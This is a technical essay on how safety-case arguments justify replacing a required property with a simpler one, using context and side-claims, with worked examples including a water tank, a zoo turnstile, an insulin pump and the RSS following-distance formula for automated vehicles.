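The GSN User Community WG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 1)* (2011), which Graydon examined, instructed authors not to use context for information that supports the validity of a claim. Under that rule, a context element can't make a claim. But in the same year four researchers, including Graydon, proposed a style of safety case in which it does. In their example, the argument that an insulin pump is safe goes through a list of credible hazards, which appears in a context element.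 The argument works only if the list is complete. No other element of the diagram makes that claim, so the context element must.

Graydon describes how this could cause reviewers to miss a hazard. Two reviewers split a large argument. One thinks the hazard list only explains a term, so he doesn't check it. The other reviews a lower part of the argument, where the same context still applies, and assumes a colleague has already confirmed that the list is complete. The same can happen with a document about how people will use the system, if the reviewer treats its description only as the scope of the argument and a reader later takes it as fact.

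Graydon's remedy is to use context elements only for definitions, in the form "X : Y". Readers then read Y wherever X appears in the argument. An author may not give a term two definitions in the same part of the argument, or define it directly or indirectly through itself. In his version of the insulin pump case, "routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. The completeness of the hazard log becomes a separate goal with its own evidence.

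This makes some diagrams wordier, which Graydon accepts for the sake of clarity. He also acknowledges that there were very few published examples to test the definition against. In a substitution step, defining "routine use" narrows the safety claim to patients who follow the guide, but doesn't assert that any patient will. Under the proposal, the safety case author has to make that assertion in a goal or an assumption, where a reviewer can see that it needs checking or has no support. CAE has no context element, as Graydon notes, so in a CAE case the condition can go in a side-claim from the start.

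Later editions of the GSN standard did not settle the matter. The Assurance Case Working Group's slides on version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) do not list a new definition of context among the changes from version 2. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) reproduces the version 3 definition, which allows a context element to hold a reference or a statement, as the first version did. Version 3 added a symbol that links a context element to a separate argument for having confidence in it, and another that lets a reviewer challenge any element. The standard thus gained official notation for the practice that Graydon had found at odds with its definition. One of the illustrations is the insulin pump diagram, with the list of credible hazards still in a context element.

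His definition was better received at the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body that maintains a common format for exchanging safety cases between software tools. A draft of version 2.4 of this format, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), credits Graydon and adopts his rules. But it also lets the author leave the definition blank and just link to a document, which brings back some of the ambiguity he wanted to remove. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, which explains how to translate GSN into this format, turns an explanatory context element into an "axiomatic" claim, which the author treats as true without further support.

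### Contracts and operational design domains

An assume-guarantee contract pairs a set of assumptions about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component gives if those assumptions hold. Computer scientists developed the idea so that separate teams could build parts of a system independently. In the main example of *Modular Assurance*, the contract for the whole system is

({A₁, A₅}, G₁)

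Here A₁ is an assumption about the world outside the system, A₅ is an assumption about what one of the system's components delivers, and G₁ is the system's guarantee. They correspond to C, Q and R respectively. In the ward example, A₅ would be "the monitor sends an alert within 10 seconds".

Stating A₅ separately from the component's own guarantee makes the component easier to replace. If the hospital buys a monitor that sends alerts within 8 seconds, someone only has to check that this meets the 10-second assumption. The rest of the ward's argument doesn't change.

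Contracts also show what supports each assumption, which must follow either from another component's guarantee or from an assumption about the world outside the whole system. If the network supplier promises delivery within 5 seconds only when at most 50 pagers are in use, the ward's safety case has to include that limit, even if nobody on the ward had thought of it.

The hospital's condition has to imply the supplier's, as contract-based design requires. When a GSN author borrows a goal from another part of a safety case, the standard requires the contexts of the two parts to be consistent. Consistency isn't enough if it means that the statements can all be true together, as the *Assurance Case Guidance* defines it. The supplier's "at most 50 pagers" and the hospital's "at most 80 pagers" are consistent, since both are true when there are 20, but the supplier has promised nothing to a hospital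 with 60. Elsewhere the guidance gives a better test for joining arguments, which allows assumptions to differ as long as the combination doesn't reduce the scope of the overall claim.

Engineers of automated vehicles state much of the context as an operational design domain, the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which they designed the system. The work of Loba and colleagues comes from a German project on automated transport between logistics centres on expressways. This setting excludes city streets, and a manufacturer might add limits on rain or speed.

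An operational design domain rarely covers everything C must include. Loba and colleagues describe public roads as an "open context", an environment that nobody can fully specify in advance because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. A lorry can stay on the permitted roads in the permitted weather and still meet a driver going the wrong way. The safety argument therefore also needs assumptions about what other road users do within the domain and how often.

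### Defects a reviewer should look for

A step can be logically valid but worthless because its context never occurs. Contradictory premises make any argument valid, because they can never all be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose the ward's safety case states that one nurse is on duty, that a nurse is always at the desk, and that the nurse on duty goes to every alert. Each statement sounds reasonable on its own, but all three can be true only on a shift without alerts. A reviewer can ask the author to name a real shift that had an alert and met every condition.

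Some contexts include the conclusion R in other words, such as "nurses always reach patients in time". This is harder to notice when C refers to another document, for example if C includes "the ward meets its response policy" and the policy requires a nurse at the bedside within 3 minutes of a patient's heart stopping. Graydon's rule against circular definitions doesn't apply here, because no term is defined through itself. The reviewer can check for the problem by removing Q and seeing whether R still follows from C alone. If it does, proving Q adds nothing, and the author needs separate evidence that the ward meets its policy.

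"The ward has adequate staff" is too vague to test, because two inspectors could visit on the same night and disagree. Graydon also recommends removing hedge words such as "usually" and "generally". "Nurses usually carry their pagers" is true even if the only nurse on duty left hers in the canteen on the night a patient's heart stopped. The 90-second limit on waiting is much better because staff can compare it with the pager records.

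The reviewer should also look for hard cases that the context leaves out. Suppose the ward's safety case applies "except during shift handovers", and there are two half-hour handovers a day. R also covers patients whose hearts stop during that hour, when the nurses may be furthest from the beds. The exclusion would be acceptable if the hospital had a separate arrangement for handovers, such as a nurse from another ward, and an argument that the arrangement works.

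Definitions can hide exclusions too. In the insulin pump case, Graydon changes "credible hazards" to "identified credible hazards" in the step that goes through the hazard log. Without "identified", readers might think the step covers hazards nobody had found. The *Assurance Case Guidance* gives an example in which a reviewer finds a threat missing from the register, and the author replies that the threat isn't realistic in the system's operating environment. That may be a good answer, depending on the evidence about the environment. The guidance also noted in 2021 that sensors were worse than human drivers at detecting cyclists and pedestrians. A manufacturer could respond by excluding roads with cyclists from the operational design domain, but this would protect cyclists only if something stopped the vehicle from driving there.

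### Conditions somebody enforces and conditions everybody assumes

The author should name who keeps each condition in C true. The hospital can enforce the limit on shifts through its rota, and it can require nurses to collect a charged pager before they start. It can't stop several patients' hearts from failing at once, so it can't guarantee the 90-second limit on waiting. It can only study past alerts, estimate how often they overlap, and add nurses until long waits become rare. R may then hold only with high probability, and the author should state this in the safety case.

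GSN uses the same assumption symbol, an oval, for a rule that the hospital checks every day and for a hope about visitors. In the insulin pump case, which Graydon reproduces, the condition that patients don't alter their pumps has both kinds of support. The case includes the claims that patients are generally considered responsible and that nobody has reported tampering. This is weak evidence, since a patient who has altered a pump has little reason to report it. The case also includes the claim that checks inside the pump would very probably reveal any tampering, and engineers can test those checks.

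A rule alone doesn't make a condition true. If the hospital requires nurses to carry pagers, the evidence for C is a record of spot checks, and the text of the rule adds little.

Engineers can sometimes turn an assumption into something the equipment enforces. At the tank, a float switch could block the pump until 400 litres are free, so nobody has to check. The condition then moves from C to Q, and the developer has to prove that the switch works.

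## Proving that the simpler property is enough

After writing down R, Q and C, the author has to show that no situation can satisfy C and Q but violate R. For the tank, this took one multiplication and one comparison. Most systems need a longer argument, and it is easy to leave out a step that seems obvious. Requirements engineers, who work out what a program must do before anyone writes it, have a method for finding the missing steps.

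### From the machine to the world

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three kinds of statement. A requirement describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification describes what the machine must do at the point where it meets the world. Domain assumptions, which they call environment properties, describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. Given the requirement and the domain assumptions, the developer looks for a specification such that

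domain assumptions, specification ⊢ requirement

where ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left by deduction. If we write C for the domain assumptions, Q for the specification and R for the requirement, this is the substitution step.

Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. A visitor inserts a coin and pushes the barrier to a halfway position, and the barrier then swings round by itself and delivers the visitor into the zoo. A small computer can lock and unlock the barrier. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so at all times

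entries ≤ coins

A teacher may insert thirty coins before the first pupil goes in, so coins and entries don't have to alternate.

The computer can't carry out this requirement as it stands. Jackson and Zave let a specification mention only events that the computer shares with the world, constrain only events that it controls, and refer only to the past. The turnstile sends no signal when somebody enters, and no computer can make a visitor pay. The requirement also has to hold after each event, when it's too late for the computer to do anything about that event.

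The turnstile does send a signal for each push. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes. It is therefore enough to guarantee

pushes ≤ coins

This is slightly stronger than the requirement because it also forbids an unpaid push in the moment before the visitor enters. Jackson and Zave consider the extra restriction unavoidable, since nothing can stop the visitor from entering after the push.

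To prevent a push, the computer has to lock the barrier. Jackson and Zave know that a locked barrier doesn't move as long as the lock and unlock signals alternate. They don't know what two lock signals in a row would do, and the mechanism might even break, so they add to the specification that the computer must always alternate the signals. This is another way to move a condition from C to Q, like the float switch on the tank.

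The last gap concerns time. When a visitor uses up the last coin, the computer has to lock the barrier before anyone else pushes it. The turnstile's hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry, and at least 10 more before the next push. Under the specification, the computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. It can wait for part of that time in case another coin arrives, which would make locking unnecessary.

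If the damper wears out so that pushes can come 500 milliseconds apart, a computer that waits 700 milliseconds before locking still meets its specification, but a second visitor can get in free. Anyone with a stopwatch could discover the problem if the safety case states the assumption that pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart. Jackson and Zave similarly note that two pushes with no entry between them would refute their assumption about the order of events. They also label every description as either a fact about the world or a wish. "A locked barrier does not move" could be either, and if everyone takes it for a fact, nobody will build a barrier that makes it true.

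The zoo also wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. No machine can guarantee this, because a police cordon might be in the way. So Jackson and Zave settle for a machine that doesn't itself prevent entry, and they require it to unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds. They concede that their derivation is too informal to count as a proof.

In her account of this work, Zave values the scheme because it defines exactly when requirements engineering is complete. The same test applies to a substitution step, which is complete when facts in C and clauses in Q cover every gap in the argument for R.

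### The substitution block and its side-claim

A safety case needs a standard place for each part of this reasoning. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) provides one in the substitution block of CAE. In this block, property Q of one model of the system, M, ensures property R of another model, N (the paper uses different letters). A model is any description of the system from some point of view, such as a list of requirements, a timing diagram or the program's code.

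Most such steps are expected to keep either the property or the model the same. If the property stays the same, the author has to show that the two models correspond. For instance, aircraft software often has both high-level requirements and more detailed low-level ones. To carry a claim of correctness from one level to the other, engineers trace each requirement to its counterparts or prove the correspondence mathematically. If the model stays the same instead, the author needs a theory that connects the two properties.

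The tank step changes both at once, because Q is about the pump and R is about the tank. It can be split into three smaller steps, each with its own side-claim:

| From | To | What changes | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump runs for at most 3 minutes at a time | The pump delivers at most 300 litres per run | The property | The pump delivers at most 100 litres a minute |
| The pump delivers at most 300 litres per run | The tank receives at most 300 litres from the start of one run to the start of the next | The model | No water enters except what the pump delivers during a run |
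| The tank receives at most 300 litres from the start of one run to the start of the next | The tank never overflows | The property | Each run starts with at least 400 litres of free space |

The first version of C failed because of the siphon, which belongs in the second row. To write that row, an author must ask how water gets from the pump to the tank and whether any gets there another way. An author who writes the proof as a single large step can easily treat the pump's output and the tank's intake as the same thing.

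Bloomfield and Rushby write the relationship as "the side-claim implies that the subclaim implies the parent claim", or C ⇒ (Q ⇒ R). This is equivalent to the form used so far, (C ∧ Q) ⇒ R. "X implies Y" means "not X, or Y", so

C ⇒ (Q ⇒ R)  =  ¬C ∨ ¬Q ∨ R  =  (C ∧ Q) ⇒ R

C needs evidence as much as Q does. The second form makes this clearer than the first, in which C looks like only a condition for using the rule "Q is enough for R".

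The equivalence also means that a missing condition can go on either side. A substitution block allows only one subclaim, so Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to repair a step that turns out to need another. Suppose the tank's owner discovers the siphon and fits a valve that closes when the motor stops. The author can extend the argument from below by replacing Q with "the pump never runs longer than 3 minutes" and "the valve closes when the pump stops". Or the author can extend it from above. The old argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that the tank never overflows during a run, and the author adds a claim that nothing enters between runs to reach the original conclusion. The second repair leaves most of the old argument unchanged, which is convenient if reviewers have already approved it.

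### Borrowing a theory

The justification for a step can run to many pages. Bloomfield and Rushby advise authors to keep it out of the argument and put it in what they call a theory, a separate document that experts in the subject write and review. The safety case then cites the theory and shows that it applies.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a teenager, Jon, who asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. In the original version of the example, the case for Tim consists of four claims: he has met the legal requirements, he has never had an accident, he has a reputation for safe driving, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. Even if all four are true, the father can't tell whether they are enough. He would need statistics on young drivers, which would soon crowd out the rest of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would have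 specialists use the statistics to write a theory of safe driving by young men. The case would still need side-claims about who wrote and reviewed the theory and whether it fits Tim.

This works only if the theory is good. A citation to a poor theory is worse than four unexplained claims, because it looks like a justification and the father may not read the theory.

A theory can be general, with parameters for each site's details. For example, it might include a proof that a tank never overflows if nothing enters except during a pump run, water enters at no more than r litres a minute, each run lasts no more than T minutes, at least F litres are free when the run starts, and r × T ≤ F. An engineer at another site can set r = 150, T = 3 and F = 500, which meets the last condition because 450 ≤ 500. The engineer still has to measure the flow and the free space, but nobody has to prove the theory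 again.

Some conditions, called preconditions, are worth checking before the work starts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a theory about requirements written in CLEAR, a notation from the aerospace company Honeywell that has tools for checking requirements. The theory isn't meant for requirements in plain English, so "the requirements are written in CLEAR" is a precondition. For the tank, a sensible precondition is that the pump has a known maximum rate. If it doesn't, the engineer needs a different argument and can skip testing the timer.

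*Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) compares a theory to a function in a computer program, which is defined once and called wherever it is needed. Whoever applies the theory still has obligations, including supplying the evidence it requires and dealing with every known objection (a defeater) listed with it. The software described in the paper turns each argument step into a logical rule that the parent claim holds if all the subclaims and side-claims hold and no defeater does. If a subclaim or side-claim has no support, the software treats the parent claim as unproved rather than false.

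They also break each claim down into an object, a property and, optionally, an environment. In the claim "the timer stops the pump within 3 minutes at temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees", the temperature range is the environment. This helps with a substitution step, because an author who leaves the environment blank has to decide that it doesn't matter. The software can check that the environment in a theory matches the one in its application, but it can't detect a siphon that nobody has described.

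### From what was measured to what is useful

Bloomfield and Rushby separate the measured claim from the useful claim just above the evidence, so that a reviewer can see where the interpretation begins.

The example about unreachable code uses a demanding test standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is on. The tests must show that each of these two conditions can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the pressure high, and one with only the pump on. Testers derive the tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code the tests run.

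If the tests achieve full coverage, every part of the code has run at least once. Code that has run is reachable, so the program contains no unreachable code. This step is deductive, given the side-claims that the tool recorded the coverage correctly and that the testers ran the same code the developer will deliver.

Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a more ambitious conclusion, that the code contains no unintended functions. If all the tests come from requirements, code that serves no requirement probably won't run, in which case the coverage tool reports a gap. But an unintended function can share its code with an intended one. For example, a line that divides by the temperature minus 40 runs in every test and counts as covered, but the program may still crash at 40 degrees. Coverage therefore doesn't show that the program is free from faults, and the theory behind the step has to define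 what counts as an unintended function.

An old example from the Second World War shows why the separation is worth the trouble. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its aircraft. Engineers had counted the bullet holes in aircraft that came back damaged:

| Part of the aircraft | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
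| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Rest of the aircraft | 1.80 |

Of the three named parts, the fuselage had the most holes, so it seemed the best place for armour. In Bloomfield and Rushby's analysis, the measured claim is that the fuselage has the heaviest damage, and the useful claim is that armour there would best improve survival. Nothing connects the two claims. To connect them, one has to ask which aircraft survived, and all the measured ones did. The engineers had actually measured how much damage each part could take on an aircraft that still got home. Aircraft with heavily damaged engines hadn't returned, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes.

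Wald's step also needs an argument that bullets struck the engines about as often, for their size, as they struck the rest of the plane. If enemy fire rarely hit the engines, the engines on returning planes would also have few holes, and armour there would do little good.

### A separate tier for sufficiency

In a proof about a program, the question of whether the simpler property is enough can come up thousands of times, once for each place where something might go wrong. In *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code*, Basir (2010) devotes a separate level of the argument to this question.

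One of her examples is code from AutoFilter, a NASA tool that writes programs for estimating a spacecraft's position and orientation. A typical program has between 500 and 1,500 lines. The safety property is that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value. Software works out a set of formulas that must be true if the program has this property, and an automatic prover tries to prove each one. Basir turns the result into a GSN diagram with three tiers:

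- The first tier explains what "safe" means here and how the proof method works.
- The second divides the claim about the whole program into claims about each variable, and then into claims about each line that reads the variable. What remains for each line is a safety condition, for instance that one entry of a certain table has a value by then.
- The third, "Sufficiency of Safety Condition", shows that each condition holds.

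The argument in the third tier is always that every path through the program to that line gives the variable a value, that nothing later on the path undoes this, and that the resulting fact implies the safety condition. For example, the program fills a table called xhatmin in lines 154 to 159 and again in line 288, and in the diagram for xhatmin each of these places leads down to a numbered formula that the prover has proved.

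It is easy to forget to check that the property is strong enough. Suppose a loop fills the first three rows of a table, nothing erases them, and the program then reads the fourth row. The author has established and maintained a fact, but it doesn't cover the row being read. The same three checks apply to a condition in C. If the condition is that a tank has 400 litres free, somebody has to drain it to that level, nothing may refill it before the next run, and 400 litres must be enough.

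Basir's first tier also lists the limits of the proofs, which assume ideal arithmetic, leave out timing and the scheduling of other processes, and don't show that the program ever finishes. The proofs also apply to an intermediate version of the code, which another step translates into its final form. The diagram then makes a single assumption that none of these limits compromises the safety claim.

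A large part of C depends on that assumption, which is unsupported. Some of it is probably harmless, since rounding a number rarely affects whether a variable has a value. The translation is more worrying because a faulty translator could drop the assignment that the proof relies on. A reviewer should ask for a separate claim about each limitation, to avoid overlooking the ones that are hard to justify.

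Basir handles another set of assumptions better. The second tier depends on complete lists of the variables and of the places where the program reads them. She assumes the lists are complete but notes that a simple inspection of the program, which software could do, could confirm this.

### A worked example: how far behind to drive

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated vehicles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The simplest rule covers two cars driving the same way in one lane. It defines a safe distance for the rear car, large enough to prevent it from hitting the front car whatever the front car does within stated limits. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, here with simpler letters:

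d = v ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v + a ρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car has a reaction time of ρ, during which it accelerates at a rate of at most a. When braking, the rear car decelerates at a rate of at least b, and the front car at a rate of at most B. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) when the front car brakes. Let the reaction time be 0.5 seconds, and let a, b and B be 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

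1. During the reaction time, the rear car may still be accelerating. It covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then brakes and needs another 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, by 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres.
4. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

This calculation compares only where the two cars stop. The rear car could stop behind the front car's final position and still have touched it on the way, so the proof must also rule this out. *On a Formal Model* does so by comparing speeds. If the cars have equal speeds at some moment, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

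That argument relies on the front car braking at least as hard as the rear car, or B ≥ b. This holds when B is 8 and b is 4. But suppose an engineer notices that loaded lorries brake gently, and lowers B to 4 when the car is behind one. If the car's own guaranteed braking is 8, the formula gives 10.25 + 27.6 − 50, which is negative, so the calculated safe distance is zero. The car actually needs nearly 1.9 metres, because it gains on the lorry during the reaction time and for another three-quarters of a second, until its stronger brakes bring it down to the lorry's speed. Lowering B looked like a better estimate but broke the proof, so B ≥ b should be written into C.

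The parts of the substitution step are now clear. R is that the car never runs into the car in front. Q is that the software orders braking as soon as the gap falls to d, that braking starts within 0.5 seconds, and that the car doesn't accelerate by more than 2 in the meantime. C contains the limits on both cars' braking. The following table shows what happens to a car that keeps the calculated 40.4 metres when C is false:

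| Actual conditions | Gap needed | Speed at impact with a gap of 40.4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 40.4 m | No impact |
| Own braking is only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 10.5 m/s |
| The front car stops dead | 65.4 m | 14.1 m/s |

The software does exactly what Q demands in every row.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, distinguishes dynamic parameters, which describe the current situation, from static ones, which stay fixed throughout a scenario. The car can measure the speeds, which are dynamic, as it drives, but somebody has to choose the braking limits in advance. On a real road, the car's own braking varies with rain, tyres and load, so a single value has to cover the worst conditions in the operational design domain. The introduction also excludes freak events from the scenario under the label "no comet", and points out that no explicit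 RSS principle corresponds to this exclusion. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore write the exclusion into C, to rule out events such as a lorry hitting a bridge pillar and decelerating at far more than 8 metres per second squared.

The proof holds for any values with B ≥ b, so engineers must choose the values themselves. *Efficient statistical validation* describes b as the minimum "reasonable" braking force, and deciding what is reasonable takes evidence and judgement. The formula can show where better evidence would help most. Doubling the reaction time to one second raises the required gap from 40.4 to 56.5 metres, while losing a quarter of the braking instead raises it to 58.8 metres. A team that has measured its software's delay to the millisecond should therefore put at least as much effort into measuring braking on wet roads and with worn tyres.

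Choosing the most cautious value everywhere makes the required gap much larger. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s² and the front car may stop instantly, the gap has to be 83.8 metres. With cars 4.6 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour at the smaller gap and about 800 at the larger one. Other drivers would also move into the space, and the car would have to brake each time to restore it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* acknowledges that the prescribed responses can be harsh, which reduces comfort and uses more fuel.

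A separate question is whether R is the right requirement. According to *Efficient statistical validation*, the ultimate goal of RSS is that the vehicle should not cause an accident, which is weaker than requiring that it never be in one. A car that brakes correctly and is then hit from behind has met the goal. Jackson and Zave weakened their requirement in a similar way when they asked only that the turnstile should not keep a paying visitor out. Weakening a requirement is legitimate if the safety case states it openly, but passengers also care about accidents that other drivers cause, and the case needs another argument for those.

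*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of several RSS rules, using models in which the cars move according to differential equations. One theorem covers cars driving in the same direction, and another covers cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both share the responsibility for avoiding a collision. The researchers treat these cases separately because they assume that a car has to stop and change gear before it reverses direction. The arithmetic became manageable only after they introduced intermediate facts that link the parts of the distance formula to the cars' motion. Such proofs protect well against algebra mistakes, but they still assume limits on braking that only measurements can support.

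### Whether the step has to be deductive

The step from the simpler property to the required one can be deductive in the tank, turnstile and following-distance examples, but specialists disagree about how far this standard should apply to safety cases in general.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive where possible, for two reasons. First, an inductive step always contains an unstated doubt, since otherwise it would be deductive, and they would rather find that doubt and write it down. Second, they want to read a finished safety case as a proof, with the evidence as its premises. They call this approach Natural Language Deductivism. It is less strict than mathematics because the premises only have to be reasonable or plausible, and the conclusion is then reasonable or plausible too.

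The philosopher Govier coined the name as a criticism. As Bloomfield and Rushby report her objection, this style doesn't adequately represent informal argument, such as debate, where people often have good reasons for a conclusion that doesn't strictly follow from them. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride" and reply that they aren't trying to describe arguments in general. A safety case has to justify a decision well enough that no remaining credible doubt could change it, and they think deductive steps suit that purpose.

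Hawkins (2025), by contrast, describes safety arguments in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* as "mostly inductive in nature". The argument and evidence support the claims only with some level of probability, not absolute certainty. He builds on Toulmin's scheme, including two parts that matter especially for inductive arguments. A qualifier states how strongly the reasons support the claim, and a rebuttal names circumstances in which the claim might be false.

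Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Hawkins that evidence is never certain, but they differ from him about where to record the doubt. Hawkins's example is again the insulin pump. The first layer of his argument divides "the pump is adequately safe for routine use" into claims about three risks: too little blood sugar, too much blood sugar, and infection. These claims would not entail the conclusion if there were a fourth hazard. Hawkins treats the layer as a proposal, and his method has the author look for challenges to it before adding the next one. He puts reasons for trusting the argument into separate confidence arguments, so that the main argument stays short and concentrates on the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a side-claim to the step itself, stating that the list of hazards is complete and that the argument considers them in combination. They would regard the argument as unfinished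 until this side-claim is supported.

The deductive standard is useful for a substitution step because an attempt to prove that the tank can't overflow fails until somebody mentions siphoning. The claim that "the timer makes an overflow unlikely" sounds equally convincing whether or not anyone has thought of siphoning. But an author can meet the deductive standard without removing any doubt. Adding the premise "if the evidence is like this, the conclusion is true" makes any inductive step deductively valid, but moves all the doubt into the new premise. This helps only if a reviewer demands support for the premise and the author can break it down into facts that somebody can check.

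Even statistical evidence can be used in a deductive argument because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a claim can itself contain a probability. Suppose a shutdown system passes 3,000 random tests. It follows that, if the system failed on 1 demand in 1,000 or more, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Engineers usually express this as 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. It doesn't follow that the system will work next time. The side-claims are that the tests were independent, that they resembled real demands, and that the testers would have noticed every failure.

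Some steps can't be handled even this way, and for these Bloomfield and Rushby accept induction. Suppose a developer argues that a new pump controller is safe because an older model worked well for ten years. No calculation can prove that conclusion from the older model's record. The developer can list the differences between the two models and argue that each is harmless, but the list may be incomplete. It is better to mark this step as inductive than to add a premise that nobody can support.

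## Challenging the step and estimating confidence in it

An author who has just proved a step tends to notice the reasons it works. A reviewer should instead assume that the step from C and Q to R contains an error, and drop that assumption only after a serious search fails to find one.

### Looking for a counterexample

A single situation in which C and Q are true and R is false refutes the step. The siphon at the tank was such a situation until the author changed C to rule it out. Another would arise if a contractor put a filter unit in the tank just after a full run, when only 100 litres are free. The unit displaces 120 litres, so 20 litres would spill, even though the pump ran for no more than three minutes and the run started with 400 litres free. C does not rule out putting a filter in the tank.

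Reviewers are more likely to find such cases if they start from a violation of R than if they reread C, which lists only what the author thought of. Water goes over the rim if there is more water, less room or a lower rim. Asking what could leave less room leads reviewers to the filter, and asking what could lower the rim leads them to a tank that tilts because the ground under one corner has sunk. Both cases reveal a missing condition, that the tank's capacity stays the same, which nobody wrote down because nobody noticed assuming it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such assumptions "unknown knowns", a term they borrow from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek.

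The Q that somebody tested may also differ from the Q in the argument. Suppose the timer measures three minutes by counting 9,000 cycles of the 50-hertz mains supply. An engineer tests it on a bench and reports that it stops the pump after 180 seconds. During a power cut, the site runs on a generator at 45 hertz, and 9,000 cycles take 200 seconds. The claim that the pump never runs longer than three minutes is then false, even though the bench report is accurate. R still holds because the tank has room for the extra 33 litres, but nobody had set aside that margin for this purpose.

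To find such gaps, a reviewer can compare the sentence in the test report with the sentence in the argument and ask for a reason wherever the wording differs. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a software example. If a side-claim about unreachable code requires testers to measure coverage on the executable, but they measured it on the source code, confidence in that side-claim is zero, however good the tests were.

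Bloomfield and Rushby's style of safety case uses only a few kinds of argument step, so they think reviewers could compile standard objections to each kind and software could apply some of them. They warn against judging a review by the number of objections it raises, because a reviewer can inflate the count with trivial variations. The method and diligence of the search for objections are a better guide, as they are when engineers look for hazards in a machine.

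### Recording an objection and answering it

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or an argument step might be wrong. The philosopher Pollock distinguished defeaters of a claim from defeaters of the reasoning behind it, and later writers added defeaters of the evidence. The filter unit casts doubt on the reasoning from C and Q to R, and the generator casts doubt on Q. An inaccurate stopwatch on the test bench would cast doubt on the evidence for Q.

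*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record defeaters in the diagram of a safety case. A reviewer who has only a suspicion can add a node that reads "I think there is something wrong here" and point it at the suspect part. Until someone resolves this defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above that one count as unsupported.

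Suppose the owner replies that the filter can't fit through the tank's inspection hatch. This reply is a small argument that needs its own evidence, and the reviewer can attack it, for example by pointing out that cleaners take the whole lid off every spring. The original objection stands unless the owner can answer that. If the owner does answer it, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping the whole exchange in the file as commentary, because the next reviewer may well have the same worry.

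When an objection stands, somebody has to change the argument or the tank. Both repairs for the siphon also work here. The owner can fit a permanent grid under the lid and add "the grid keeps solid objects out" below the step, next to Q. Or the author can weaken the step's conclusion to "pumping never makes the tank overflow" and add "nothing else makes it overflow" above it. With the second repair, the author has to promise more in writing, because "nothing else" covers the sinking ground as well as the filter. With the first, the author still relies on the ground not causing an overflow but can easily forget to say so.

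The owner may also accept the objection as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this if the likelihood of being wrong, combined with the worst consequence, is below an agreed threshold. They also warn that the number of such risks matters. A reviewer might tolerate ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool, but not a hundred. The tank's spare 100 litres can absorb ten small doubts of 5 litres each, such as condensation dripping from the lid, but not twenty-five, which could add up to 125 litres.

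Software can show which claims have open objections, but it accepts some claims without testing them. Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, it treats an assumption as true, and also the lowest claim about a piece of evidence once that evidence is present, whatever its quality. If the author enters C as an assumption, the check can succeed even though nobody has visited the site, so a reviewer has to attach the objection to C by hand. GSN leaves even more to people, since it marks a refuted element with a large X and experts decide what this means for the rest of the argument.

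A search for objections could go on forever. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would stop it when no remaining credible doubt could change the decision, the same standard they set for the whole case. They call this standard "very demanding", and whether a case meets it is a matter of judgement, since there may be conditions nobody has thought of.

### How much a piece of evidence adds

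A high probability for Q after a test doesn't show that the test was any good, because Q may have been almost as probable before. Confirmation measures separate the contribution of the evidence from what people believed already. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including one that Keynes proposed in 1921 and one that Good and Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. With E for the evidence, and P(Q | E) for the probability of Q given E, they are

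Keynes = log [P(Q | E) ÷ P(Q)]

Good = log [P(E | Q) ÷ P(E | ¬Q)]

Keynes's measure compares belief in Q before and after seeing the evidence. Good's measure requires the assessor to estimate how likely the same evidence would be if Q were false. Both measures are zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against Q.

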